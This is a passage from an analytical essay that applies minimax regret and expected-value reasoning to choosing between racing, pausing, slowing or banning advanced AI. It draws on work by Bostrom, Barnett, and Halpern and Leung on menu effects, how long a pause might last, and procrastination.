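To promote Race, the recipe uses Easy as the state k. The lowest payoff in the four-option table is 0, and the lowest benchmark is 80, in Hard. The recipe therefore produces an option with a payoff of 100 + 80 = 180 in Easy and 0 elsewhere, which is the Crash programme at v = 180.

In state k, y falls exactly b − m short of the new option. Every other existing option falls further short, because y was the best of them in that state. The new option has the worst payoff in the table in every other state and falls at least b − m short of the benchmark in each, so its maximum regret is also at least b − m. So y has the smallest maximum regret, provided that its regret in every other state is no more than b − m.

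According to the proof in the 2022 paper, y's other regrets are always below b − m. This isn't quite right, though the lemma still holds. For example, the pause is uniquely best in Hard, so the recipe is to add an option with a payoff of 80 + 80 = 160 in Hard and 0 elsewhere, perhaps an emergency safety programme that would be useless in the other two states. The pause has a regret of 90 in Backfire, which is above the proof's limit of 80. It still wins, because the new option has a regret of 100 in Easy, and the slowdown, the ban and Race have regrets of 110, 120 and 160 in Hard. Any claimed payoff between 140 and 180 for the safety programme would make the pause win. Supporters of pausing can therefore use the same device as supporters of racing, and in this table a wider range of payoffs works for them.

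The recipe sometimes produces only a tie, but making the new option worse in the other states will break the tie. Halpern and Leung illustrate this by giving their delivery robot a fourth choice whose gains and losses are twice those of carrying on.

| Robot's choice | Payoff, 1 broken | Payoff, 10 broken | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
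| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Stop and count | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| New choice | 20,000 | −20,000 | – | 20,000 |

Before the new choice is added, the robot should stop and count. Afterwards it should carry on, even though the new choice ties for last. Anderson and Zachary's recipe also gives the new choice 20,000 if one cake is broken, but −10,000 if ten are, so it would tie with carrying on at a maximum regret of 10,000. Doubling that loss to 20,000, as Halpern and Leung do, removes the tie.

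The pause's effect on the choice between Race and the ban also nearly fit the recipe. On that two-option menu, the ban is uniquely best in Hard, the lowest payoff is 0 and the lowest benchmark is 40, so an option designed to promote the ban would pay 80 in Hard, as the pause does. The pause pays much more in Easy than the recipe requires, but its payoff of 0 in Backfire keeps it from winning.

Adding several options can make minimax regret select even an option that is not uniquely best in any state. Someone could add one extreme option for each state, with its payoff there chosen so that the favoured option has the same regret in every state. Any rival that does worse than the favoured option in at least one state then has a larger maximum regret. The added options also lose if each does badly enough outside its own state.

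Anderson and Zachary note that Lemma 1 also holds when regret is measured from the menu's average payoff, if the added option is extreme enough, but not when regret is measured from the median.

### When the added option is part of a package

Real policies often combine separate measures, and a measure that nobody adopts can affect whether another goes ahead. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs add together. Negative costs are savings.

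| Project | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | −2 |

If only X and Y are available, minimax regret permits either, since each has a largest regret of 1. If Z is also available, the rule permits only Y, whose largest regret is then 2. Adding Z rules out X even though Z is not chosen in either case.

The benchmark test explains this if we apply it to packages. In scenario C, the best package without Z saves 2, but Y and Z together save 4. This adds 2 to the regret of every package without Z in that scenario. The regret of X and Y together rises from 1 to 3, while the regret of Y alone rises from 0 to only 2. In AI policy, measures that are sensible individually would need the same check on their combinations.

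### Why a dominated option cannot win

The ban won the three-option menu, but no added option can make it win again while the slowdown is available. The slowdown scores 50 points more than the ban in Easy, 10 more in Hard and 30 more in Backfire. Regret for both options is measured against the same benchmarks, so the ban's regret is larger by those amounts whatever else joins the menu. Its largest regret therefore exceeds the slowdown's by at least 10. Lemma 1 does not help the ban, because a dominated option is never uniquely best.

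A supporter of the ban would do better to dispute the slowdown's payoffs. If the slowdown's payoff in Hard were only 30, it would no longer dominate the ban, and adding a suitable option could again make the ban the minimax regret choice. They could also argue that the slowdown isn't really available.

Adding a dominated option doesn't change the verdict either. When the stricter ban, which yields 30 in every state, is added to Race and the original ban, the largest regrets stay at 40 for Race and 60 for the original ban. In this respect, minimax regret is more stable than people's choices. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment on what psychologists call the decoy effect, in which 36% of 106 people preferred a good pen to $6 in cash. When a different group of 115 people could also choose an ugly pen, only 2% took it, but the share taking the good pen rose to 46%.

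Gulko and Leung propose a rule that reproduces the effect. Their *maximin safety* measures how far each option stays above the worst one on the menu in each state, then picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. Race and the ban tie when they are the only options, because each is the worst in some state and so has a smallest margin of 0. Adding the stricter ban breaks the tie in favour of the original ban, which is then at least 10 points above the worst option in every state, while Race is still the worst in Hard.

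A report that compares AI policies with a few hopeless alternatives could therefore influence someone who follows maximin safety, and perhaps many ordinary readers. It would not influence someone who follows minimax regret if those alternatives are hopeless in every state. For that, the report would need to add an alternative that looks better than every other option in at least one state.

### A payoff that nobody can check

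Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who choose between firms' projects by minimax regret can be manipulated through artificial options. The Crash programme suggests why this would be hard to police in a dispute about AI. An advocate of racing could move the verdict just by getting others to accept a figure between 170 and 190 as the programme's payoff in Easy, even if they all still think the programme is reckless.

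The advocate could get the same verdict by exaggerating Race's payoff. If the advocate claimed that Race's payoff in Easy was more than 170 instead of 100, Race would beat the slowdown even without the Crash programme on the menu. But the government would then adopt Race, and if the world turned out to be Easy, people could see how far the results fell short of the claim. A false claim about the Crash programme would not be exposed this way, because nobody would carry the programme out.

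If an advocate of Race claims too much for the Crash programme, minimax regret selects the Crash programme itself. The advocate can avoid this by describing the programme as more dangerous. If its payoff in Backfire were −50 instead of 0, its largest regret would be 140, and Race would win for any v between 170 and 240. Critics who argue that the programme is even worse than it looks would therefore widen the range of v in which adding it to the menu helps Race.

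All of this can happen without bad faith. The benefits of unrestricted AI in a world where it is safe are speculative, and one sincere analyst might put them at 160 on this scale and another at 175. The first would recommend the slowdown and the second Race, even though both reject the Crash programme and agree on every other number in the table.

An analyst can calculate how high a new option's payoff must be before adding it could make another existing option beat the slowdown. In the four-option table, it must exceed 170 in Easy, 140 in Hard or 150 in Backfire. The best payoffs currently in the table are 100, 80 and 90. Whether any AI policy could do that much better than the best one listed is a hard question, but it is easier to argue about than whether v is 160 or 175.

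## Whether "pause" means never building or building later

The running example lists the permanent ban and the conditional pause as separate options, but in public debate both are called a "pause". Some people who call for a pause want nobody ever to build AI beyond a certain level, while others want time to make it safe and expect to build it afterwards. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes dropping the word for this reason. It distinguishes a lasting global moratorium from measures that slow development to gain time. A lasting moratorium would need a strictly enforced international agreement and institutions that could maintain it as technology changed. Slowing development could start with one country's safety rules, even if nobody in its government worried about extinction.

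People who agree about stopping now can still disagree about whether to build AI later. One reader of the post thought a moratorium of years or decades could be very valuable, "but only if we eventually lift it", since a permanent one would itself be a catastrophe. The post's author replied that a moratorium lasting well beyond decades would be very desirable if feasible.

### Two readings and two verdicts

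Suppose Easy and Hard are the only states, leaving Backfire out for now. If "pause" means never building, the choice is between Race and the permanent ban. Both options' largest regrets occur in these two states, so minimax regret still picks Race. If "pause" means building later, Race can fall 80 points short of the conditional pause, but the pause can fall only 10 short of Race, so the rule picks the pause.

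| Meaning of "pause" | States | Largest regret of Race | Largest regret of the pause | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Easy, Hard | 40 | 60 | Race |
| Later | Easy, Hard | 80 | 10 | Conditional pause |
| Never | Easy, Hard, Backfire | 40 | 60 | Race |
| Later | Easy, Hard, Backfire | 80 | 90 | Race |

Building later is better than never building in both Easy and Hard, and either improvement alone would change the verdict. If the pause had a payoff of 90 in Easy but only the ban's 40 in Hard, the largest regrets would be 40 for Race and 10 for the pause. If its payoff were 80 in Hard but only 40 in Easy, they would be 80 for Race and 60 for the pause. So in these two states, the case for a pause over racing holds even if researchers don't use the extra time well, as long as somebody lifts the pause when AI turns out to be easy.

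Restoring Backfire doesn't change the choice between Race and the ban, because development never resumes under the ban and so there is no rush. But it brings back the conditional pause's regret of 90, so Race beats the pause.

That result is sensitive to the pause's score in Backfire. If the pause scores p there, its regret is 90 − p, which is below Race's 80 whenever p is more than 10. Someone who thinks the rush would be very bad but would still leave the world with 15 points instead of none should therefore pick the pause over Race. Two people who agree that a pause might end in a dangerous rush can reach opposite verdicts because they differ slightly on how bad the rush would be.

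### A pause that nobody lifts

A conditional pause could also fail by lasting too long. Add a state called Stuck, in which AI built now is safe but a pause, once begun, would never end. Like Backfire, it has to be a fact about the world that holds whether or not anyone pauses. Race pays 100 in Stuck, as it does in Easy. The pause pays 40, the same as the permanent ban, because it has become one. With Backfire left out, the regrets are:

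| Option | Easy | Hard | Stuck | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 − 100 = 0 | 80 − 0 = 80 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 80 |
| Conditional pause | 100 − 90 = 10 | 80 − 80 = 0 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 60 |

The pause still beats Race. A pause that becomes permanent has a regret of 60 points if AI was safe all along, but racing has a regret of 80 if it wasn't. The pause loses only if permanent stagnation is worth less than 20. Adding a state in which AI is hard and the pause sticks would not change this ranking, because the pause would score 40 there and Race 0.

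The threshold of 20 applies only when Race is the only alternative. If the permanent ban is also on the menu, its largest regret is 60 too, so the ban and the pause tie. The pause does at least as well as the ban in all three states, but this doesn't break the tie because minimax regret compares only the largest regrets. If a stuck pause were even slightly worse than an openly chosen ban, the ban would rank first.

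The pause has to be worth much more in Stuck if differential slowdown is also an option. Slowdown involves no stop that could become permanent, so we can assume it is worth 90 in Stuck, as in Easy. If only Easy and Hard are possible, the pause beats it, with a largest regret of 10 against 30. Adding Stuck raises the pause's largest regret to 60 and leaves the slowdown's at 30, so the pause would have to be worth more than 70 in Stuck to stay ahead. An advocate of pausing may therefore be able to justify it over racing but not over slowing down.

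In none of these comparisons does it matter how likely sticking is. The regret of 60 counts in full whether one pause in a million sticks or nearly all of them do. Expected value treats the matter very differently. Let h be the probability that AI is hard, and s the probability that a pause would stick if AI is easy. Then

average for Race = 100(1 − h)

average for the pause = 80h + (1 − h)(90 − 50s)

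If h is 20%, Race averages 80. The pause averages 88 if it can't stick, 84 if s is 10%, 80 if s is 20%, and 68 if s is 50%. For anyone who trusts these numbers, the choice between them depends on the chance of sticking. Under minimax regret, that chance matters only when someone decides whether sticking is plausible enough to include as a column.

### Bostrom's case for building later

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the elements of an answer to how much permanent stagnation is worth, though it addresses a different question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when people alive today should want AI far beyond human ability to arrive. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, while going without it brings a small daily risk of death that adds up. Waiting could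 help if a better surgeon is on the way, but the patient could die in the meantime. Outside the analogy, about 170,000 people die every day.

He maximises the expected remaining years of life of people who already exist, and gives future generations no weight of their own. Later versions of the model also adjust for the quality of those years, discount distant ones, and count each extra year for less than the last.

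The simplest version offers only two options, launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

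On the running example's scale, where a fatal launch is worth 0 and a successful one 100, these figures make never building worth roughly 3 if success gives people 1,400 years of life, and 67 if it gives them 60. The pause must be worth more than 20 in Stuck to stay ahead of Race, so the choice between them can depend on how much longer one expects superintelligence to let people live. Someone who values each extra century less than the one before would put never building above 3 in the 1,400-year case.

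The 97% figure looks like an argument for racing, but it only compares now with never. Bostrom's next model allows launching later. It assumes that safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe by a constant proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Write P for the current risk, k for the continuous rate at which it shrinks, and m₀ and m₁ for the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. A little more delay reduces the risk, but some people die who would have lived to benefit. On these assumptions the gain and the loss balance when

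P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the best moment to launch is when the risk has come down to 18.6%. If it falls by 50% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is 3.4%. The resulting delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
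| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it doesn't fall at all, waiting achieves nothing. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, never launching gives 40 expected years, launching now gives 700, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. In this model, a pause of nearly a decade can therefore be the best option even when never launching is by far the worst.

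The results depend on how future life is valued. A 3% yearly discount on future life lengthens the 9.4-year delay to 11.3 years. It also changes the advice from launching immediately to never launching when the risk starts at 50% and never falls. With the same discount, but life twice as good after a successful launch, the 11.3-year delay shrinks to 6.7 years.

A later model lets the speed of safety work vary. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) itself, rather than only its forerunners. In his first scenario, where AGI is available from the start, the risk falls at 70% a year for 3.6 months, at 25% for another year, at 5% for five years, and at 2% from then on. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if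 it is 80%.

Those lengths are the points at which Bostrom assumes that progress slows down, so they are hardly independent findings. His qualitative conclusion is more robust. A month of pausing adds the most safety just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the initial risk is 20%, and AGI would otherwise arrive in five years with the risk falling by 5% a year until then, his model implies that AGI should arrive at once, followed by a pause of 1.3 years. That is a pause in the "later" sense, although it would start much later than the conditional pause in the running example.

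Many readers objected to what the model leaves out. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointed out that people want things that a count of life-years misses, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he would endorse the focus on existing people only as one component of a fuller view. The short delays depend a good deal on giving future people no weight. Another reader calculated that if people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the best delay for an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year rises from 8 months to 11 years. They would still expect about 1,000 years of life each.

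### Barnett's case that a pause could last indefinitely

One danger of pausing that Bostrom lists is that a brief moratorium might become a "de facto permaban". Matthew Barnett had made that worry central to his argument in a 2023 debate on pausing AI, which the blogger Scott Alexander reviews in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was.

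Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose an indefinite pause. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable end and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

He saw three ways this could happen. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, as many have for human cloning. They could extend a temporary ban, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to close every plant. Or they could make the rules so strict that nobody can comply, which Barnett thought had partly happened to nuclear power in the United States. He also named moratoriums that ended quickly, including the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974. A few precedents on each side make both outcomes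 believable, but they can't do much to narrow a range as wide as 10% to 50%.

His better argument is about AI itself. If developers must prove a system is safe before they can resume, and the main fear is a system that hides its intentions, then no inspection may ever be enough. He doubted that developers could meet such a standard within decades. One delay could also lead to another. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so the longer it lasted, the bigger the jump in capabilities when it ended. Governments that foresaw this might prefer to extend the pause again.

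Barnett thought the drawbacks of a pause would grow with time while the benefits of extra research diminished. As computing became cheaper, more people would be able to train a dangerous system, and stopping them for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. Nora Belrose shares this concern. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she argues that a global pause that achieves its supporters' aims is unlikely, and that enforcing one would in any case raise the risk of permanent tyranny to an unacceptable level.

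The replies mostly disputed the step from an "extended" pause to an "indefinite" one. David Manheim, who favours strict international regulation, came to accept that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he was not convinced that a policy would stay in place once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. Zach Stein-Perlman answered that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting totalitarianism to maintain it, and that a pause could provide most of its benefits without being indefinite.

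Alexander also expects a pause to be temporary, because enforcement would fail once people could train powerful AI on a laptop. When he set a forecasting tool to severely limit AI developers' computing power, its predicted date moved only from 2040 to 2070. But he was not fully reassured, since people a century ago would hardly have believed that California could stop building houses. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI ends in death or severe decline within a century at more than 50%. On that view, a pause that never ends would probably lead to something worse than a plateau, and 40 may be too high a payoff for it.

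Others in the debate wanted a long pause and didn't see its length as a defect. Rob Bensinger argues in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* that a long pause is necessary because nobody yet knows how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable or safe. That reason implies building later, though perhaps much later. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

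Barnett and Bostrom are arguing about different things. Bostrom's pause ends in a launch, except where his model finds that never launching is best. Barnett asks what happens if people intend to build later but drift towards never building. His definition of an indefinite pause also covers many cases between the two, such as a pause that began without a predictable end but ended successfully after 15 years. He did not find a truly permanent pause particularly plausible, so his 10% to 50% is not an estimate of the chance of Stuck.

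Neither Bostrom nor Barnett uses minimax regret. Bostrom assigns probabilities and maximises expected value, while Barnett weighs costs against benefits informally, with rough probabilities. A reader who treats Barnett's warning as decisive because the outcome it describes is likely can't also claim support from minimax regret.

### What makes "later" credible

A promise to resume is worth little if the condition for resuming is vague or impossible to meet. Bostrom thinks that permitting AGI once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify sensible criteria precisely enough. He also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous a system is and tests it repeatedly as safety work proceeds. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, with no fixed launch date. In his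 first scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In the second, where progress stays faster for longer, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.23 years but slightly raises the risk. He says this works only if the people in charge are willing and able to base the decision on test results.

A fixed level of acceptable risk is a better condition for lifting a pause than a delay that restarts at each review. In Bostrom's basic model, the advice is to launch when the risk falls to a fixed level, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to that level. This answers one reader's worry that the model would always give the answer "wait three years", so that the launch never came. But if officials tighten the level whenever a system is about to meet it, the pause can last forever without anyone having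 decided that it should.

An end date is simpler to check. The best-known request for one, a 2023 open letter, asked laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. According to *Pause For Thought*, thousands of people signed the letter, yet the organisers of the debate could find nobody to defend its proposal. Most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, so the pause would change little. And when it ended, developers could use six months of hardware progress all at once.

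The running example shows when minimax regret favours a pause with a fixed end date. Leaving out Backfire again, suppose such a pause has a payoff of 90 in Easy and in Stuck, since it can't get stuck, and w in Hard, where it may end before AI is safe. If the menu also contains Race and the conditional pause, minimax regret selects the fixed-date pause when w is between 20 and 80. At w = 50, for example, its largest regret is 30, against 60 for the conditional pause and 80 for Race. If w is below 20, the pause ends too soon to be selected. Removing Race from the menu raises this threshold from 20 to 30, because the best payoff in Stuck drops from 100 to 90. This assumes that the end date holds, and the German moratorium's did not.

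Whether a pause becomes permanent also depends on who can end it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to stop alone and use its lead for safety work. Such a pause is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, since he puts the current lead at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer. He thinks it would be more likely to outlast its purpose if it came from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopted it as a practical measure. A tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because it would leave nowhere for development to continue.

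Bostrom describes how a body with full control over timing might keep putting off the launch even though each decision looked reasonable. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few decades. By then, a new group has taken over, with its own reasons for delay. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or a global authority would have no competitors.

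In the list that Alexander quotes, Belrose predicts that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research, and that the countries inside it would quarrel over when to end it. If they never agreed, the result could be Stuck. She also expects progress in countries outside the pause to force a hurried exit, which is Backfire. Tighter enforcement makes Backfire less dangerous but Stuck more likely.

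With both states in the table, the conditional pause beats Race only if its payoff is above 10 in Backfire and above 20 in Stuck. Minimax regret therefore takes into account how bad each danger is but not how likely it is. If stricter enforcement raised the pause's payoff in Backfire from 0 to 15, the rule would switch from Race to the pause, even if the same enforcement made Stuck almost certain. It would switch back only if enforcement also lowered the payoff in Stuck below 20, which a global police state might well do.

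## Postponing a pause and reconsidering the plan

Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause, like any plan to continue now and stop later, works only if somebody does stop. Someone using minimax regret can choose such a plan and then, when the time to stop arrives, choose to continue, even without new information. This can happen because an option has lapsed during the wait, which changes the benchmarks for measuring regret.

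### The student who never studies

Halpern and Leung's *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2016) illustrates the problem with a student who has an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be hard or easy. The first day of play is worth p₁ to her and the second p₂. If the exam is hard, she gains g₁ by studying on both days and loses g₂ by never studying. If it is easy, her score doesn't matter to her.

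| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam |
|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | g₁ | 0 |
| Play, then study | p₁ | p₁ |
| Play on both days | p₁ + p₂ − g₂ | p₁ + p₂ |

Halpern and Leung assume that g₁ lies between p₁ + p₂ and 2p₁ + p₂, and that g₂ lies between p₂ and 2p₂. If the exam is hard, two days of study are therefore better than two days of play, but not overwhelmingly better. The penalty for never studying is between one and two times the pleasure of playing on the second day.

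On the first day, if she plans to study on both days, her largest regret would be p₁ + p₂, if the exam were easy. If she plans to play and then study, her largest regret would be g₁ − p₁, which is smaller. If she plans to play on both days, it would be g₁ + g₂ − p₁ − p₂, which is larger than g₁ − p₁ because g₂ exceeds p₂. So she plays on the first day and plans to study on the second.

The next day, she can no longer study on both days. If she compares only the two remaining plans, her largest regret is p₂ if she studies and g₂ − p₂ if she plays. The second is smaller because g₂ is less than twice p₂, so she plays again. Halpern and Leung note that standard decision theory has trouble explaining this kind of procrastination, particularly when the procrastinator learns nothing new.

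### A pause planned for next year

Setting p₁ = 3, p₂ = 2, g₁ = 6 and g₂ = 3 gives an AI version of the example, where continuing replaces playing and pausing replaces studying. These payoffs are illustrative, separate from those in the running example, and on a smaller scale. The only states are Easy and Hard.

| Plan | Easy | Hard | Regret in Easy | Regret in Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
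| Pause in both years | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Continue now, pause next year | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Never pause | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Minimax regret picks the postponed pause. A year later, pausing in both years is no longer possible, and the best payoff available in Hard has fallen from 6 to 3.

| Plan still available | Regret in Easy | Regret in Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now, as planned | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 |
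| Continue | 5 − 5 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

The decision maker therefore continues and ends up never pausing, even though that plan ranked below the postponed pause a year earlier. No new evidence about AI has come in, and no payoff has changed.

Once the early pause is no longer available, both remaining plans have 3 points less regret in Hard. Never pausing had its largest regret there, so its maximum falls from 4 to 1. The maximum for the postponed pause falls by less, because its regret of 2 in Easy is unchanged. Minimax regret therefore switches from the postponed pause to never pausing. The decision maker changed the winner by removing a losing option through waiting, whereas in the three-option menu of Race, the ban and the conditional pause, the winner changed when a losing option was added.

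Someone using maximin would keep to the plan. The postponed pause has a worst payoff of 3, compared with 0 and 2 for the other two plans, so they would choose it at the start and still prefer pausing to continuing a year later. Someone who maximises expected payoff would never have chosen the postponed pause. Never pausing is best if the probability of Hard is below five ninths, and pausing in both years is best if it is above. At five ninths, those two plans each have an expected payoff of 3.33, while the postponed pause always gives 3.

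The decision maker could also postpone the pause repeatedly. If they faced a fresh choice every January between pausing at once, pausing the following year and never pausing, with the same payoffs, minimax regret would always recommend pausing the following year.

### Keeping the forgone option in the benchmark

A *forgone option* is one that earlier choices have removed. Halpern and Leung's remedy is to keep such options in the benchmark. This requires two menus, one that sets the benchmark and another that lists what the decision maker can still do.

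If the early pause stays in the benchmark, the best payoff in Hard is still 6 in the second year. The largest regret is then 3 for pausing and 4 for continuing, the same as at the start, so the decision maker pauses as planned.

Halpern and Leung prove that this holds generally. If the benchmark menu never changes and the decision maker learns nothing that rules out a state, minimax regret produces no *preference reversals*, meaning that a plan that was among the best at the start is still among the best at every later point where it remains available. With a fixed benchmark and the same states, each plan's largest regret is a fixed number, so a plan with the lowest number still has the lowest after other plans are removed. Minimax regret therefore satisfies the contraction property, which it violates when the benchmark shrinks with the menu. The result also covers versions of the rule that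 use sets of probabilities.

They also show that anyone who ignores forgone options is bound to reverse in some cases. Suppose options A and B will still be available tomorrow, and a third option, either C or D, is available only today.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret with C | Largest regret with D | Largest regret with A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
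| B | 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| D | 0 | 3 | – | 2.1 | – |

Today, the best plan is to choose B if the third option is C, and A if it is D. Tomorrow the choice between A and B looks the same in both cases, so a decision maker who disregards the past must choose the same option in both and so abandon the plan in one. With these numbers, they abandon the plan to choose A.

Losing the option of a pause could also reverse a decision in the running example. Suppose a legislature compares Race, the permanent ban and the conditional pause, settles on the ban, and then takes so long to draft it that a conditional pause is no longer possible. With only Race and the ban left, minimax regret picks Race, so the legislature would drop the bill. If the legislature still includes the lost pause when it calculates regret, the rule still picks the ban.

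### When new information arrives

Keeping forgone options is not always enough if the decision maker learns something along the way. In Halpern and Leung's second example, the exam can be short or long as well as hard or easy. The student has played on the first day and will find out whether the exam is hard before she decides what to do on the second. Her regrets are:

| Second day | Hard, short | Hard, long | Easy, short | Easy, long |
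|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Play | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

She has two rival estimates of the probabilities. The exam is certain to be hard and short under the first, and the other three cases are equally likely under the second. She trusts the second less, so she multiplies each plan's expected regret under it by 0.6. Each plan's score is the larger of its two expected regrets after that reduction, and she wants the lowest score.

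Before she hears anything, studying scores 1 on either estimate. Playing scores 0 on the first and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on the second. So she plans to study.

If she then learns that the exam is hard, the second estimate's weight drops to 0.2, because it gave that outcome only one chance in three. That estimate now implies a long exam. Studying still scores 1, but playing scores only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If she learns instead that the exam is easy, the first estimate is ruled out and the second gets full weight, so studying scores 2.5 and playing scores 1.5. She plays in both cases, so she could have predicted that she would drop her plan before hearing the answer.

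The plain minimax regret rule can't go wrong in quite this way if its benchmark stays fixed. Without probabilities, a plan's maximum regret overall is the larger of its maximum regret if the answer is "hard" and its maximum regret if the answer is "easy". If playing had the smaller maximum regret after both answers, it would also have had the smaller maximum regret at the start. A single answer can still change the choice. For example, proof that AI is easy would make a planned pause pointless, but a sensible plan can provide for that in advance.

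For the versions with probabilities, Halpern and Leung work out what conditions the decision maker's beliefs must meet to rule out reversals. Roughly, a plan's overall regret must be calculable from its regrets after each possible answer. This requires a rich set of estimates. If a hard exam is likely on one estimate and hard exams are long on another, the set must also include an estimate on which hard exams are both likely and long. There is no obvious reason why the opinions of real AI forecasters would form such a set.

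### The objection to counting lost options

Consequentialists, in the decision-theoretic sense, hold that it is irrational to care about options that are no longer available. Halpern and Leung report the economist Mark Machina's description of this view, in which the decision maker snips the decision tree at the point they have reached, throws the rest away, and chooses among the branches that remain.

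The AI example gives this objection some force. In the second year, pausing is 1 point better than continuing if AI is hard, and 2 points worse if it is easy. The remedy requires the decision maker to pause anyway, because a pause that should have started a year earlier would have scored 6. A minister would struggle to persuade anybody to stop AI development for that reason. The remedy could also require two governments with identical prospects to act differently because one of them once had a better option.

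Halpern and Leung answer that people do think this way. Someone considering a new job may compare it with what they could have had if they had chosen a different career years ago. This is a fair description of how people think, but it does little to show that the comparison is wise. Their better argument is that ignoring options that are no longer available can make a decision maker inconsistent, predictably abandoning plans for no new reason. They claim only that keeping such options in the comparison is "arguably" more rational, and allow that there may be reasons to leave them out.

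A consequentialist can also question the original plan. If pausing in both years had never been possible, minimax regret would have recommended never pausing, because its largest regret would have been 1, compared with 2 for the postponed pause. The postponed pause looked best in the first year only because pausing in both years, which the rule rejected, was also an option. On this view, making the plan was a mistake, and dropping it a year later corrects that mistake.

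Halpern and Leung describe earlier work on this problem by the economist Takashi Hayashi, who observed that changes in the menu and changes in belief can each cause reversals. He also showed that a consequentialist, who ignores forgone options, can avoid reversals only by having a single set of probabilities at every point after the first. From then on, minimising regret is the same as maximising expected payoff. A government that turned to minimax regret because its experts disagreed about the probabilities would therefore have to settle the disagreement by the second year.

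### Foreseeing one's own reversal

A decision maker can also accept that the reversal will happen and plan around it. Economists call her *sophisticated*. She starts from the last decision, works out what she will actually do there, and removes from today's list any plan she would not carry out.

In the AI example, a sophisticated decision maker knows that she would continue in the second year, so postponing the pause is not a real option for her. She must choose between pausing in both years, which has a largest regret of 5, and never pausing, which has a largest regret of 4, so she never pauses. The procrastinator also never pauses, but starts out planning to pause in the second year.

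With a slightly larger benefit from an early pause, foresight would change what happens. Suppose that pausing in both years is worth 7.5 in Hard instead of 6:

| Plan | Largest regret in the first year |
|---|---|
| Pause in both years | 5 |
| Continue now, pause next year | 4.5 |
| Never pause | 5.5 |

The procrastinator again plans to pause next year and again continues instead, because the second-year regrets are still 2 for pausing and 1 for continuing. The sophisticated decision maker rules out the postponed pause and stops at once. This happens for any payoff between 7 and 8. A government that suspects it will keep putting off a pause may therefore have a reason to pause now, even though it would prefer to pause later if it could trust itself to do so.

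A sophisticated decision maker still has to decide whether plans she can't trust herself to follow belong in the benchmark. Hayashi leaves them out, along with forgone options. Including such plans would make no difference in this example, because the postponed pause is not the best plan in either state.

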